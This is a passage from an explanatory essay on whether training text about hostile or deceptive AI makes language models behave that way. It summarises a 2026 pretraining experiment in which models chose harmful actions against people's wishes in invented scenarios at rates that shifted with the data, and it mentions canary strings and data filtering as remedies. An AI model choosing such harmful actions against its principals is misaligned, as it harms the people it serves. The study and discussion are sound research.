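Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including novels about murderous computers and essays predicting that AI will deceive its makers. If a model learns from these works how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings could make the behaviour they describe more common.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on collections of documents with different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. They then asked the models what an AI should do in invented situations where it could act against people's wishes. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a much clearer effect, cutting the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The further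 training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

This is better evidence than the Reagan anecdotes, because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. But the models were small by the standards of 2026, and answering a question about an invented situation is different from running a power network for a year. The researchers also added large numbers of artificial documents, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding one more scenario to trillions of words, which is probably almost nothing. The worry is about the whole body of such writing, which no single author controls.

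The results also suggest a remedy that lets people keep publishing warnings. Developers can leave stories of hostile AI out of the training data or add accounts of AI behaving well. Writers can help by including a *canary string*, a unique code that lets developers find the page and exclude it. This works only if developers look for the code, and it won't catch the reviews, summaries and arguments that people write in response to a successful story.
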